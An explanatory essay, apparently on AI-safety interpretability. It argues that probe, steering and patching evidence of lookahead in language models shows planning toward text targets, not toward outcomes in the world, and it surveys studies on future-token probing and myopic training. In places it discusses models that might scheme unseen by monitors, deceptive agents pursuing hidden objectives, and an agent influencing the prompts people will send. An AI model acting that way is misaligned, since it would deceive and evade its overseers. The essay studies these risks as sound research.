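# Why evidence that language models look ahead to future tokens does not show planning over outcomes in the world

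## What is the difference between planning a text and planning for an outcome in the world?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the start of a document, the network assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the document and runs the network again. Several research groups have found that the numbers inside such a network often carry information about words it has yet to write. They have also found that this information sometimes shapes the words in between, and some of them call this planning.

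In its older sense, "planning" means choosing an action to bring about an outcome, such as making a phone call now so that the plumber comes on Thursday. Worries about planning in AI systems are mostly about this kind. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) begin from the concern that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without its monitors noticing. Scheming is planning for an outcome. Their experiments test whether a model prepares for a word, such as "accountant", and so writes "an" instead of "a" before it. That is a good question, but answering it does not show whether a model can scheme.

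### Reading and altering the inside of a model

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that in the first phase of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as news articles, computer code and forum conversations. Each prediction is for one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model reads and writes text one token at a time. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of its probability to "Paris". Training makes many small adjustments to the model, each of which raises the probability of the token that came next in the document. The text a model writes after a prompt is its continuation. Developers usually then train the model on dialogues to bring its replies closer to the ones they prefer.

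At each token position, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers search hidden states for features, which are directions or units that respond to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit".

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a model's hidden states. To find out whether a model holds information about the word three places ahead, they collect hidden states from many sentences, label each with the word that came three places later, train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. A good score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it, let alone that it has planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many future tokens from the model's hidden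 states, even though the task requires no planning.

Researchers have to change a piece of information inside a model to find out what it does. In steering, they add a direction to the hidden state or suppress one while the model writes, and observe the output. Hanna and Ameisen gave models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and found that features for "accountant" were active before the model had written "a" or "an". When they set those features to zero, the model became less likely to write the correct "an". Steering also works on broader traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites experiments in which injecting a feature for sycophancy or sarcasm made the assistant's replies sycophantic or sarcastic.

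Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the hidden state from another run. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of Ohio is", then replace the state at "Texas" with the state at "Ohio". If the model then answers "Columbus" in the Texas run, the copied state carried the identity of the place.

Unlike probes, which show only correlations, steering and patching give causal evidence. But they test only the effects of what the researcher chose to alter. They can show that a representation of "accountant" leads a model to write "an" without showing what purpose, if any, the model has for writing "accountant".

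### The parts of a plan

A plan needs a goal, some options, a model of what each option leads to, and a choice based on that model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) cites the view from cognitive science that people plan in roughly this way, by simulating actions and their outcomes in an internal model. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes a game-playing agent in which all these parts are explicit. The agent gives a language model the current state of the game, a candidate action and the rules it has worked out so far, and the language model predicts, in ordinary sentences, the state and reward that would follow. The agent can repeat this for each possible action and compare the predictions before it moves.

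To plan, a system needs a target, options to choose between, and a forecast of what each option will do. A simple thermostat doesn't plan, because it has a target and two options but no forecast of what the heating will do. Nor does a weather service, which forecasts very well but has no options to choose between.

A language model that prepares for a word may well have a target ("accountant"), options (the articles "a" and "an"), and a model of what each option leads to (some knowledge of which words go together). Hanna and Ameisen build these parts into their definition of latent planning, which is planning in a model's hidden states. The definition has two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later token or concept must cause the model to write it. In backward planning, the same representation must also cause the model to write intermediate words that make the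 later one fit. They use "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show how a model could meet the first condition but not the second. A model may represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and may fail to write "Austin" if a researcher removes that representation. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably didn't cause the model to write "is".

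The target in this definition is a text target. This is a property of the continuation itself that a model selects its words to produce, such as ending in a given rhyme. An outcome target is a state of affairs beyond the text, and a model with such a target selects its words because they would bring it about. Whether a text does bring the outcome about depends on the text-to-outcome link, meaning the facts that determine what happens in the world once the text exists.

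A target within the text is enough to explain why Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on "rabbit" before it writes the line that ends with that word. Whether two words rhyme depends on how English speakers pronounce them, which is a fact about the world, but the line rhymes as soon as it is complete, even if nobody ever reads it.

The *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a closely related distinction. It defines a goal-agnostic system as one that nobody can correctly describe as having unconditional preferences about external states of the world. This is a demanding condition on everything a system does, under every prompt. An outcome target can be much smaller, since even a single reply has one if it is written to produce a single effect.

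### Why a fixed world hides the difference

Let y be a continuation that a model might write, and let w be the facts about the world that its effects depend on. The text-to-outcome link is a function f_w, where f_w(y) is the outcome of writing y given those facts. A text-directed system gives each continuation a score g(y) and favours those with high scores. An outcome-directed system has a measure U of how good an outcome is, and favours continuations for which U(f_w(y)) is high.

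Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where they compare several hypotheses about what a language model is internally. They call whatever a system keeps track of in the world its "camera". For a predictive model, the camera is the process that collected its training data, and the model outputs the observation that this camera is most likely to show next. A deceptive agent's camera tracks its own objective, such as the number of paperclips in the world, and the agent selects the output that causes the camera to show the best result. The likelihood of a text is an instance of g(y), and the quality of the result is an instance of U(f_w(y)). Hubinger and colleagues do not examine what happens to this contrast in an experiment where w stays the same, and the argument here depends on that step.

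If a hotel keeps a guest's deposit, the guest might ask a model for a letter that will get it back. The model could write a friendly request or a letter that cites consumer law, but the result of either one depends on how the hotel's owner responds.

| | Owner who digs in when threatened | Owner who ignores friendly letters |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly request | Deposit returned | Deposit kept |
| Letter citing the law | Deposit kept | Deposit returned |

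A text-directed system whose g favours friendly prose writes the friendly request to either owner, while an outcome-directed system whose U favours the return of the deposit adapts the letter to the owner. If an experimenter runs a thousand trials, all with the owner who digs in when threatened, both systems write a friendly letter every time.

If w has the same value w₀ in every trial, we can define g₀(y) = U(f_w₀(y)). Because w₀ is constant, g₀ depends only on y, so a text-directed system can use it as its score. That system would make the same choices as the outcome-directed system. More trials with the same w₀ would not distinguish the two systems, because their scores agree on every possible y, including the continuations that the experimenter never sees.

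The experiments on lookahead vary the prompt, but this does not avoid the problem. A new first line needs a new rhyme, so the score should strictly be g(x, y), where x is the prompt. However, the new line changes only which continuation fits, not what any continuation would bring about. The experiments therefore vary x but not w.

Two systems that always make the same choices could still differ in their hidden states. One might forecast the owner's reaction to a letter and score that forecast, while the other scores the letter's friendliness directly. A researcher who found the forecast, altered it and saw the letter change would learn something that the letters alone could not reveal. This experiment would still be a way of varying w, because it alters the model's representation of the link between the letter and the reaction. Altering the representation of an upcoming word would not distinguish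 the two systems, because the word is part of y in both cases and either system could represent it in advance.

If a fixed world makes the two systems indistinguishable, then results from a fixed world also cannot rule out the outcome-directed system. In those experiments, a model that chose its rhymes to please a reader would look the same as one that chose them to complete couplets. The text target is the better explanation only because it accounts for the same results without assuming a U or an f_w.

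*Grounded World Model* (2026) reports a robotics case in which the difference between scoring an option and scoring its predicted result determined whether a system worked at all. A robot was told where a cube should go, and its planner picked one of twelve candidate movements. One version of the planner scored an encoding of the present scene together with a rendering of the robot's movement, without predicting how the scene would respond. It succeeded in 8 per cent of training tasks and 9 per cent of test tasks, about the 8.3 per cent expected from picking at random. The rendering showed only the robot, so the cube's new position did not appear in anything the planner scored. This was only one particular scorer, however, and another that had learned directly which movements succeed might have done much better. Its behaviour would then have looked as though it had predicted where the cube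 would go.

### A model that predicts a writer with goals

Varying w is not enough to show that a model plans for an outcome in the world. Suppose we tell the model about one owner in half the trials and about the other in the rest. If the letters differ, a score that depends on y alone can't explain the difference. But the information about the owner is in the prompt, and a text-directed system can respond to the prompt, so it could also write different letters for the two owners.

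Most people who write letters of complaint want their money back and adapt the letter to its recipient. A model trained to predict such letters will give a high probability to the legal letter when the prompt describes an owner who ignores friendly ones. Its score is g(x, y) = P(y | x), the probability that a text beginning with x continues with y. If the writer of such a text would choose the y with the highest U(f_w(y)), and x makes w clear, then P(y | x) is highest for that y. The predictor's output therefore changes with w exactly as the outcome-directed system's does, even though its score doesn't depend on whether the deposit is returned.

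Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes the writer Janus's view that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, simulates how texts play out, much as physics determines how events do. In one anecdote, a user asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. On this reading, the model completed a text about a question and then a text about a clever machine, without trying to answer the question either time.

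According to Hubinger and colleagues, a language model infers from its prompt which states of the world would most likely have produced the text so far, and uses these to predict the text to come. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor of human writing has to represent those surroundings as well as the author. For example, if a prompt reports that a researcher has started a project and asks for the result one year later, the predictor has to work out what the researcher does in between. Such a system may contain a rich model of the world, including f_w, and use all of it to predict the next token. It follows, although Hubinger and colleagues do not put it this way, that finding a model of the world in a network's hidden states is not enough to show that the network has an outcome target. One would also need to show that the network uses this model to choose words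 by their effects.

Their pure predictor is "myopic", meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and never makes one prediction worse to make later ones easier. They write that it would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts unless it were predicting an agent that would, and the whole difficulty lies in that exception.

Marks and colleagues give a more everyday example, from a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a base model has gone through only the first phase of training). Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has wanted the same job for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference to hurt her chances. To continue the story well, a model has to represent David's aim and how a lukewarm reference serves it, but this does not show that the model has that aim itself.

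Marks and colleagues defend the view that something similar holds for the assistant that users talk to, which is also a character whose words the network predicts. They are unsure how complete this account is. At one extreme is the "operating system" view, on which the network simulates what the assistant would probably do and has no goals beyond that. At the other is the masked "shoggoth" view, on which the network has its own agency and plays the assistant for its own reasons. If the shoggoth view were right, the network could be aiming at an outcome in the world even while every sentence the assistant wrote looked like good prediction.

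It may not matter much to the hotel owner which of these is true, since a letter has the same effects whether a schemer or a predictor of schemers wrote it. The discussion below the *FAQ* on goal agnosticism contains a similar concession that, although an ideal predictor maximises an objective that is not defined over states of the world, a prompt can condition it into an agent that has preferences about them.

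Hubinger and colleagues also remark that predicting the behavior of agents such as humans should take some optimization. If we take this remark further than they do, it blurs the contrast between predicting and planning. A predictor might produce the legal letter because it has learned that people send such letters to such owners. Or it might go through the letters the writer could send, predict the owner's response to each, and give the highest probability to the letter with the best predicted response. In the second case, the computation contains every part of a plan for an outcome, even though the target comes from the prompt and disappears when the prompt changes. So "the model predicts a writer with goals" and "the model plans over outcomes" can both be true of the same text. We can still hope to distinguish between a target the model takes from the writer it predicts and a target it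 has regardless of the writer. The two lead to different letters when the writer is ignorant or clumsy. If the model has learned something about the owner that the guest in the prompt does not know, a predictor writes the letter the guest would write without that knowledge, while a system trying to recover the deposit uses it.

Behavioural tests have the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues list possible markers of agentic behaviour. One test compares how a model behaves when told that people will try to do whatever it says with how it behaves when told that they will ignore it. They warn that a predictive model conditioned to behave like an agent should also show more of these markers. They suggest giving humans the same test, because a model that behaves much more like an agent than people do is probably not just predicting a person. They concede that it could still be predicting something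 more agentic than a person.

### Is text the only world that a language model has?

Someone might object that the distinction cannot apply to language models, because they only take in and produce text and never encounter the people or things it describes. If so, a text target is the only outcome target a model could have, and choosing "rabbit" in advance is as much planning over outcomes as it could do.

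The objection has a point about the first phase of training. In that phase, the model predicts each next word in an existing document from the document's own earlier words, not from its own guesses, which researchers call teacher forcing. A bad guess doesn't change the text that follows, so the model gets no practice in acting and seeing what happens.

A system that receives and sends only text may still plan for outcomes in the world. A manager who runs a distant warehouse by letter also handles only text, but his letters get crates moved. We can find out whether he is trying to get the crates moved or to write good letters by seeing what he writes when the two goals call for different letters. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar case, taken from earlier work on predictive systems, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. The picture corresponds to text, and the diamond to the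 world. A thief may take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera so that the picture stays the same. A system that acts to preserve the picture and a system that acts to preserve the diamond behave alike as long as nobody tampers with the camera.

A model's text can have real effects in the world. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, which developers build by wrapping a language model in a larger architecture with a memory and routines for reflecting and planning. These agents observe and act through text, and existing technology can place them in real-world settings, for example by letting a language model control a mobile robot. The outcome of the model's text then depends on the robot's motors and the room it is in, so the same command can produce different outcomes in different rooms.

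*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey that covers using language models as simulators, draws a related distinction between text world models and ordinary language models. It defines a text world model by its transition function, the rule that leads from a state of an environment and an action to the next state. Both kinds of model take in and produce text, but knowing which words tend to follow which is different from knowing what an action does, even when the result is described in words. The survey allows that prompting alone can turn an ordinary language model into a text world model, so an ordinary model can contain knowledge of what actions do. Whether it uses that knowledge to select the words it produces is a separate question.

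The distinction is harder to apply when the outcome is itself a text. For example, a model that operates a computer through a terminal writes a command and gets text back. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) sorts such environments by whether they keep a state of their own. A terminal does, and its state changes with each action; in web search, the only state is the conversation so far. Suppose a model writes a command so that the terminal will print "all tests passed". Its target is a string of characters, but it is still an outcome target, because what the terminal prints depends on files and programs that the command does not determine. *Qwen-AgentWorld* is about a different kind of model, which plays the terminal's part and predicts its reply. That model can write "all tests passed" itself without any test having run. The string is then part of the model's own output, y, so a text target fully accounts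 for it.

A text target lies inside the model's own continuation, while an outcome target has to come about through something the continuation causes, even if the target itself consists of words. A model that chooses an early word to suit its own later word has a text target. If it asks a question in order to get a "yes", it has an outcome target, because the reader has to supply the "yes". Hubinger and colleagues mention the possibility of an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy and accepts some poor predictions now to make later ones easier. If it did this by influencing the prompts that people will send, it would be aiming only at text but would still have an outcome target, because other people write those prompts.

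Notes that a model writes for itself and reads back later are harder to classify. As long as the notes come back unaltered, we can treat them and everything after them as a single continuation, and a text target is enough. But if a person or a program can edit the notes in between, what the model reads back depends on w again.

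## What can be read from a model's internal state about words it has not yet written?

Researchers can use probes to recover a fair amount about a language model's next few tokens, and something about its next paragraph, from a single hidden state. But later words are often easy to guess from earlier ones, so a probe's score means little without a baseline.

### How to train and score a probe for a later token

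*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which a good model continues with "New York City". At the word "in", the hidden state has to contain information about "New", because the model is about to write it. The paper tests whether the state also contains information about "York".

To find out, a researcher trains a probe on hidden states from one layer. The label for each hidden state is the token that the model predicts two places later. In the simplest case, the probe is a matrix W, and multiplying the hidden state h by W gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts W, but not the model, until the labelled token tends to get the highest score. The researcher then counts how often the top-scoring token matches the label on texts not used in training.

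Suppose a probe uses a model's hidden state to predict a token the model has not yet written, and is right 25 per cent of the time. A bigram table, which lists the token that most often follows each token and doesn't use hidden states, is a fairer baseline for this result than random guessing. GPT-J, the model in *Future Lens*, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a random guess would almost never be right. A probe can do better by picking up regularities, such as "York" often following "New" or "the" often following "of", whatever else the hidden state contains.

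### Several tokens from one hidden state

GPT-J has six billion parameters and 28 layers. Pal and colleagues trained their probes on hidden states from 100,000 positions in the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on, and tested them on 1,000 more. They used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the probes' scores apply to the more predictable parts of the text.

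Their best method uses the model itself as the probe. They take the hidden state at "in" and transplant it into a second run of GPT-J, at the last position of an unrelated prompt. The prompt consists of ten vectors trained to bring out what the state contains about later tokens. With states from the middle layers, the method correctly predicted the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a bigram table.

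The 48 per cent probably overstates what the hidden state contains. Pal and colleagues feed the second run "New" before it predicts "York". GPT-J has learned that "York" tends to follow "New", so it may get some answers right without using the transplanted state. The bigram table also records this pattern, but it is a much cruder predictor than a network with six billion parameters. A better comparison would give GPT-J the same trained prompt and the same "New", without the transplanted state.

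The simple matrices avoid this problem because they receive only the hidden state at "in". At layer 14, where the trained prompt did best, their predictions of the token after next were correct about 25 per cent of the time. The accuracy possible from the state alone may lie between 25 and 48 per cent, since Pal and colleagues could be correct that some of the information is in a form that only the model's later layers can read. When Pal and colleagues replaced the trained prompt with ordinary ones, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", the method did no better than the bigram table.

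The trained prompt worked best where GPT-J was confident about its next token. It found the token after next 95 per cent of the time when that confidence was above 90 per cent, and 26 per cent of the time when it was below 30 per cent. Its accuracy on names of several tokens, such as "New York", was 44 per cent, no higher than elsewhere, which suggests that the method does not mostly work by completing names.

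### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked whether the hidden state at the end of a prompt already contains information about the whole response. They trained probes to predict six properties:

- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- the animal that the model introduces into a story
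- the option that the model picks in a multiple-choice question, after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement matches the truth

The main experiments covered eight models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model always wrote its most probable next token, so it had exactly one response to each prompt. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

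The probes beat chance for all six properties. Chance was one in four for the animals, one in five for the multiple-choice options and one in two for the last two properties. The probes also beat chance when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, such as a different collection of maths problems. Probes with more than 128 hidden units did no better, which is evidence against the probes doing all the difficult computation themselves.

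These scores are hard to interpret because Dong and colleagues enlarged their datasets with hidden states from partly written responses, cut off several tokens before the animal or the answer appeared. If a story is about to introduce "a chatty parrot", a hidden state at "chatty" may well reveal more about the parrot than the prompt does. However, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment using only the last token of the prompt, and the result held. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the original study, they got an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. F1 is a measure of accuracy, and guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25. Two of their Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

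A probe can predict the animal from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues go further and define "response planning" as any case where a probe can predict a property of the response from such a state better than a trivial guess would. They acknowledge that they have not established whether the information the probe uses influences what the model writes.

### The next paragraph

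*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to decode an entire paragraph before the model wrote it. It used the hidden states of its main model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at the token for the blank line that the model puts between paragraphs.

They decoded these states in two ways. The first method copies the hidden states at every layer onto a blank-line token in an otherwise empty prompt, and the model then generates text from there. The second uses a linear map, trained on 100,000 examples, to turn the hidden states into 1,024 numbers in the format of SONAR, a separate system that encodes passages of text as numbers and decodes them back into text. Another model then measured how similar each decoded paragraph was to the one Llama had written, with 1 as the highest score.

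| Source of the paragraph | Mean similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Empty prompt with copied hidden states | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt with the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| Llama again, with all the earlier text | 0.82 |

The hidden states therefore gave about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. They revealed the subject much better than the details. GPT-4o-mini judged 76 per cent of the paragraphs from the linear map to be at least in a related field, compared with 4 per cent of those from an empty prompt. Only 3 per cent shared details with some supporting facts. In one example, the real paragraph advised readers to learn what triggers their migraines. The linear map produced repetitive advice about migraines, and the copied states produced a paragraph about sleep.

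A paragraph about migraines probably comes from a text about migraines. The hidden states at the blank line are computed from all the text so far, so a decoder that found only the topic of that text would already do much better than the empty prompt, which contains no clue to the topic. The first five tokens of some paragraphs contain no clue to it either.

A second experiment partly answers this. Pochinkov and colleagues had a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, write pairs of paragraphs on different topics, and applied the copying method to the tokens around the break. Over 20 pairs, the decoded text's average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 just before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. In a text that moved from blockchain to Mayan architecture, similarity to the blockchain paragraph fell at the blank line. If the hidden state only summarised the text so far, the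 decoded text would still have resembled the blockchain paragraph.

But the new topic can come from the prompt. In a related experiment, the user asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. The model could retrieve the second topic from the prompt when it reached the blank line. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that Gemma is "relatively myopic". When they tried to decode an outline of a whole document from Llama's state at the start, they recovered the general subject about half the time and very few details.

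### What else could explain a good score?

The hidden state is computed from the text so far, and cannot contain any information about the future that this text lacks. If x is the text so far, h the hidden state and y the continuation, then

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the model always writes its most probable token, so x determines y completely. All the information about the animal is already in the prompt, and would be there even if the model had not yet read it. A probe can therefore show only that the information is easier to extract from the hidden state than from some other source, and this requires a comparison with the other source.

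Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that counts in twos. After "6", its hidden state must contain something about 6 or 8. A probe that has learned to answer "12" whenever it finds "8" will correctly predict the token two places after "8". The probe gets from 8 to 12 itself, and the model may not compute 12 until it reaches that position. Hanna and Ameisen also mention an even simpler case, a model that always writes the same token.

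Researchers have developed several baselines to deal with such problems. One is the control task, which tests how much a probe can learn by memorising. For a probe that predicts later tokens, a researcher could assign every token in the vocabulary a random partner and train the same probe to name the current token's partner. Nothing in the model connects a token with its random partner, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised the pairs. If the probe scores 60 per cent on the real task and 55 per cent on this one, much of its success on the real task may also come from memorising. The gap between the two scores is called the probe's selectivity.

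An input-only baseline tests how well the text alone predicts the label. The researcher trains a predictor on the words of the prompt, or on a different model's encoding of them, without using the hidden states of the model being studied. For example, one of Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is among the options. Anyone can guess which option a competent model will choose, and an input-only predictor probably could too. Its score would show how much of the probe's success is due to the question being easy.

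An untrained-network baseline uses a copy of the model with random weights. Even without training, the copy's layers mix information about earlier tokens into later hidden states, and a probe may extract it. If the probe does nearly as well on the random copy as on the trained model, its success has little to do with anything the model learned to do to prepare for later tokens.

None of the three studies used a control task or an untrained network. Pal and colleagues' bigram table is an input-only baseline, but a weak one because it uses only a single token. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with chance. Pochinkov and colleagues compared theirs with an empty prompt and with prompts that revealed part of the coming paragraph, but they did not test how well the earlier text alone would predict that paragraph. They warn that, because of correlations, a sufficiently complex probe might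 infer plans that are not there.

Dong and colleagues have a partial reply. For some properties, such as the length of the response, their probes did worse on early layers than on middle ones, which they take as a sign that the probes pick up something the model computes rather than a simple correlation. But their story prompts for base models all end with the word "Continuation:". In the earliest layers, the hidden state at that word contains little information about the story, so a probe could score poorly there even if the whole prompt predicted the response well.

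### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a probe that beats all these baselines may find information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen cite work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes did this. The information might also be a by-product of predicting the next token. The model could then use it at later tokens, but that would not show that the model had prepared it for them.

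Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better. Probes on the hidden states predicted the lengths much more accurately than either. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan more than they can report, but the probes may instead combine separate clues about length, such as the type of question, in a way that the models never do.

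Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result with activation patching. They paired each story prompt with another that had led the same model to write a story with a different animal. While the model continued the first prompt, they replaced its hidden states at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from the second prompt. If the information the probe found there determines the animal, the first story should now contain the second story's animal.

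This happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every patched model. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the animal did not change. The patch was more effective in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen models, but it still usually failed.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the state at the last token of the prompt determines which animal appears. Because the patch covered every layer, it replaced everything that the probe could have read at that position. But it left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the story's opening sentence. The model could have stored its choice at an earlier token, or at several tokens at once, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they would then have had to change all of them. Or it could have used the opening sentence again to choose the animal only when it needed one. Dong and colleagues found that their probes predicted the animal well at the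 start of a response, less well in the middle and better again towards the end. They interpret this as a plan that fades while the model attends to local wording, but the pattern would also fit a model that works out the animal afresh.

Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the model does any planning in these stories, because the words before the animal do little to prepare for it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many other animals are small and curious, so the model could have written "a small, curious" without already representing "fox".

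### From use to an outcome

A probe can decode information about later words from a model's internal state even if the model does not use that information. Evidence that the model does use it would still not show that the model plans for an outcome in the world.

Suppose that in the patching experiment, copying the hidden state from a parrot story into a fox story had produced a parrot every time. The model would then be using the state to choose the animal. But it might write "parrot" because the prompt asks for an animal and a parrot suits the story, or because a parrot would make a child laugh and ask for more. The hidden state could be the same in either case, and copying it would then have the same effect.

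The probes in these studies could not have found a target outside the text, because every label the researchers chose can be worked out from the finished response, without any record of what happened when somebody read it. Dong and colleagues write the property that a probe predicts as g(y), a rule applied to the response y, such as counting its tokens or finding the animal in it. The later tokens in *Future Lens* and the encoded paragraphs in *Parascopes* are also properties of y.

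Two of Dong and colleagues' six properties depend on facts outside the text, but these facts are not outcomes of the response. One medical question asks for the effect of damage to the median nerve, and a model answered "winging of scapula". To label this answer, the researchers needed to know that the correct option is "ape thumb". The label is therefore a relation r(y, k) between the response y and the answer key k. The response doesn't affect k, because damage to the median nerve produces ape thumb whatever the model writes. The answer is already right or wrong before anybody reads it. If a doctor then relied on it, the effect on the patient would be an outcome in the world, but the probe's labels don't include such effects.

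Pochinkov and colleagues hope that tools like theirs will eventually help people understand a model's "original intentions" before it completes an output. A perfect version of their decoder would print the next paragraph before the model wrote it, so someone monitoring the model could stop a harmful paragraph in time. But if the paragraph were a friendly letter to a hotel owner, the monitor would still not know whether the model was trying to get the deposit back or just writing the kind of letter that guests write.

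## Does a model prepare for later tokens, or does it just leave useful traces?

A hidden state can contain information about a later word for two reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In pre-caching, the model computes something because later predictions will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In breadcrumbs, the model computes something to predict the next token, and it happens to be useful later too.

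Suppose a model is reading "The chefs". To predict "are" and not "is", it has to represent the subject as plural. This representation is a breadcrumb because it also helps predict "their" six words later, without the model having to prepare for that word. Now suppose the model is reading "Ann packed 37 boxes of 54 pencils each". At "54", the next word is "pencils", and multiplying 37 by 54 doesn't help predict it. If the model computes 1,998 at that point because the total comes up later, it is pre-caching.

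Probes usually can't distinguish these explanations, because the hidden state contains the information in both cases. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models without the part of the training signal that rewards pre-caching, and measured how much worse those models were.

### How training can reward preparation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute hidden states at every position in the text. Attention lets the computation at each position use the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones. The loss at position j, ℓ_j, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training computes the gradient, which is how much the total loss changes when each weight changes slightly, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

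A transformer uses the same weights θ at every position, which makes it hard to see what the computation at each position contributes. Wu and colleagues therefore imagine a separate copy of the weights for each position, θ_1, …, θ_n. The prediction at position j depends only on the copies up to j, so the total loss is

ℓ(θ_1, …, θ_n) = Σ_j ℓ_j(θ_1, …, θ_j).

If all the copies are equal to θ again, the chain rule gives

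∇_θ ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

For a text with three positions, the terms are:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | ∇_{θ_1} ℓ_1 | ∇_{θ_1} ℓ_2 | ∇_{θ_1} ℓ_3 |
| Computation at position 2 | 0 | ∇_{θ_2} ℓ_2 | ∇_{θ_2} ℓ_3 |
| Computation at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇_{θ_3} ℓ_3 |

The terms on the diagonal adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction at that same position. The terms above the diagonal adjust the computation at an earlier position i to improve the prediction at a later position j. If h_i stands for the hidden states at position i, each of these off-diagonal terms is a product:

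∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j = (∂h_i/∂θ_i)ᵀ ∇_{h_i} ℓ_j, for j > i.

The factor ∇_{h_i} ℓ_j measures how the earlier hidden states affect the later loss, including through the positions in between. The factor ∂h_i/∂θ_i measures how the weights affect those hidden states. If storing 1,998 at "54" would lower the loss several words later, the full term pushes the weights towards computing it there, even if that makes the prediction of "pencils" slightly worse.

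### Measuring preparation by taking away the reward

Myopic training leaves out the off-diagonal terms. The model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training treats them as constants, so the loss at position j can't change the computation that produced them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) had already proposed blocking gradients in the attention layers.

Wu and colleagues call weights θ̃ myopic if

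θ̃ ∈ argmin_θ Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ).

The last argument of ℓ_i is the copy of the weights at the position that makes the prediction, and the other copies produce the past that it reads. The condition means that, given the past produced by θ̃, no other weights would make better next-token predictions. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best model of any kind:

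myopia gap = min_{θ̃ myopic} ℓ(θ̃, …, θ̃) − min_θ ℓ(θ, …, θ).

If the gap is small, a model can do almost as well with breadcrumbs alone. But an ordinary model might still pre-cache a great deal, making worse predictions at some positions and better ones later. To measure this in a particular model with weights θ*, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus:

bonus(θ*) = max_θ Σ_i [ℓ_i(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓ_i(θ*, …, θ*, θ)].

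The bonus is how much predictions would improve if the past hidden states stayed the same and the computation at each position served only that position's prediction. A large bonus means the model gives up a lot of accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

Researchers can only estimate these quantities by training models and comparing their losses. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to myopic weights, but their proof assumes a loss with a single lowest point, and the losses of real transformers do not have one. A measured gap in loss may therefore partly reflect how easy each kind of model is to train.

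### A task that requires preparation

To see whether a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task in which preparation is very useful. The input is a sequence of 64 random numbers x_n, each with a switch z_n that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At each position the model has to output

t_n = z_n · Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) · x_n.

When the switch is off, the model only copies the current number. When it is on, the model must add up the sines for the previous ten numbers. The sine for the current number, sin(10x_n), is never part of t_n, so computing it at position n can only help at later positions.

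The models had two layers. A model that prepares can compute one sine at each position in its first layer, then use attention in its second layer to gather ten of them and add them up. Without preparation, the second layer has to gather ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder with the same number of weights.

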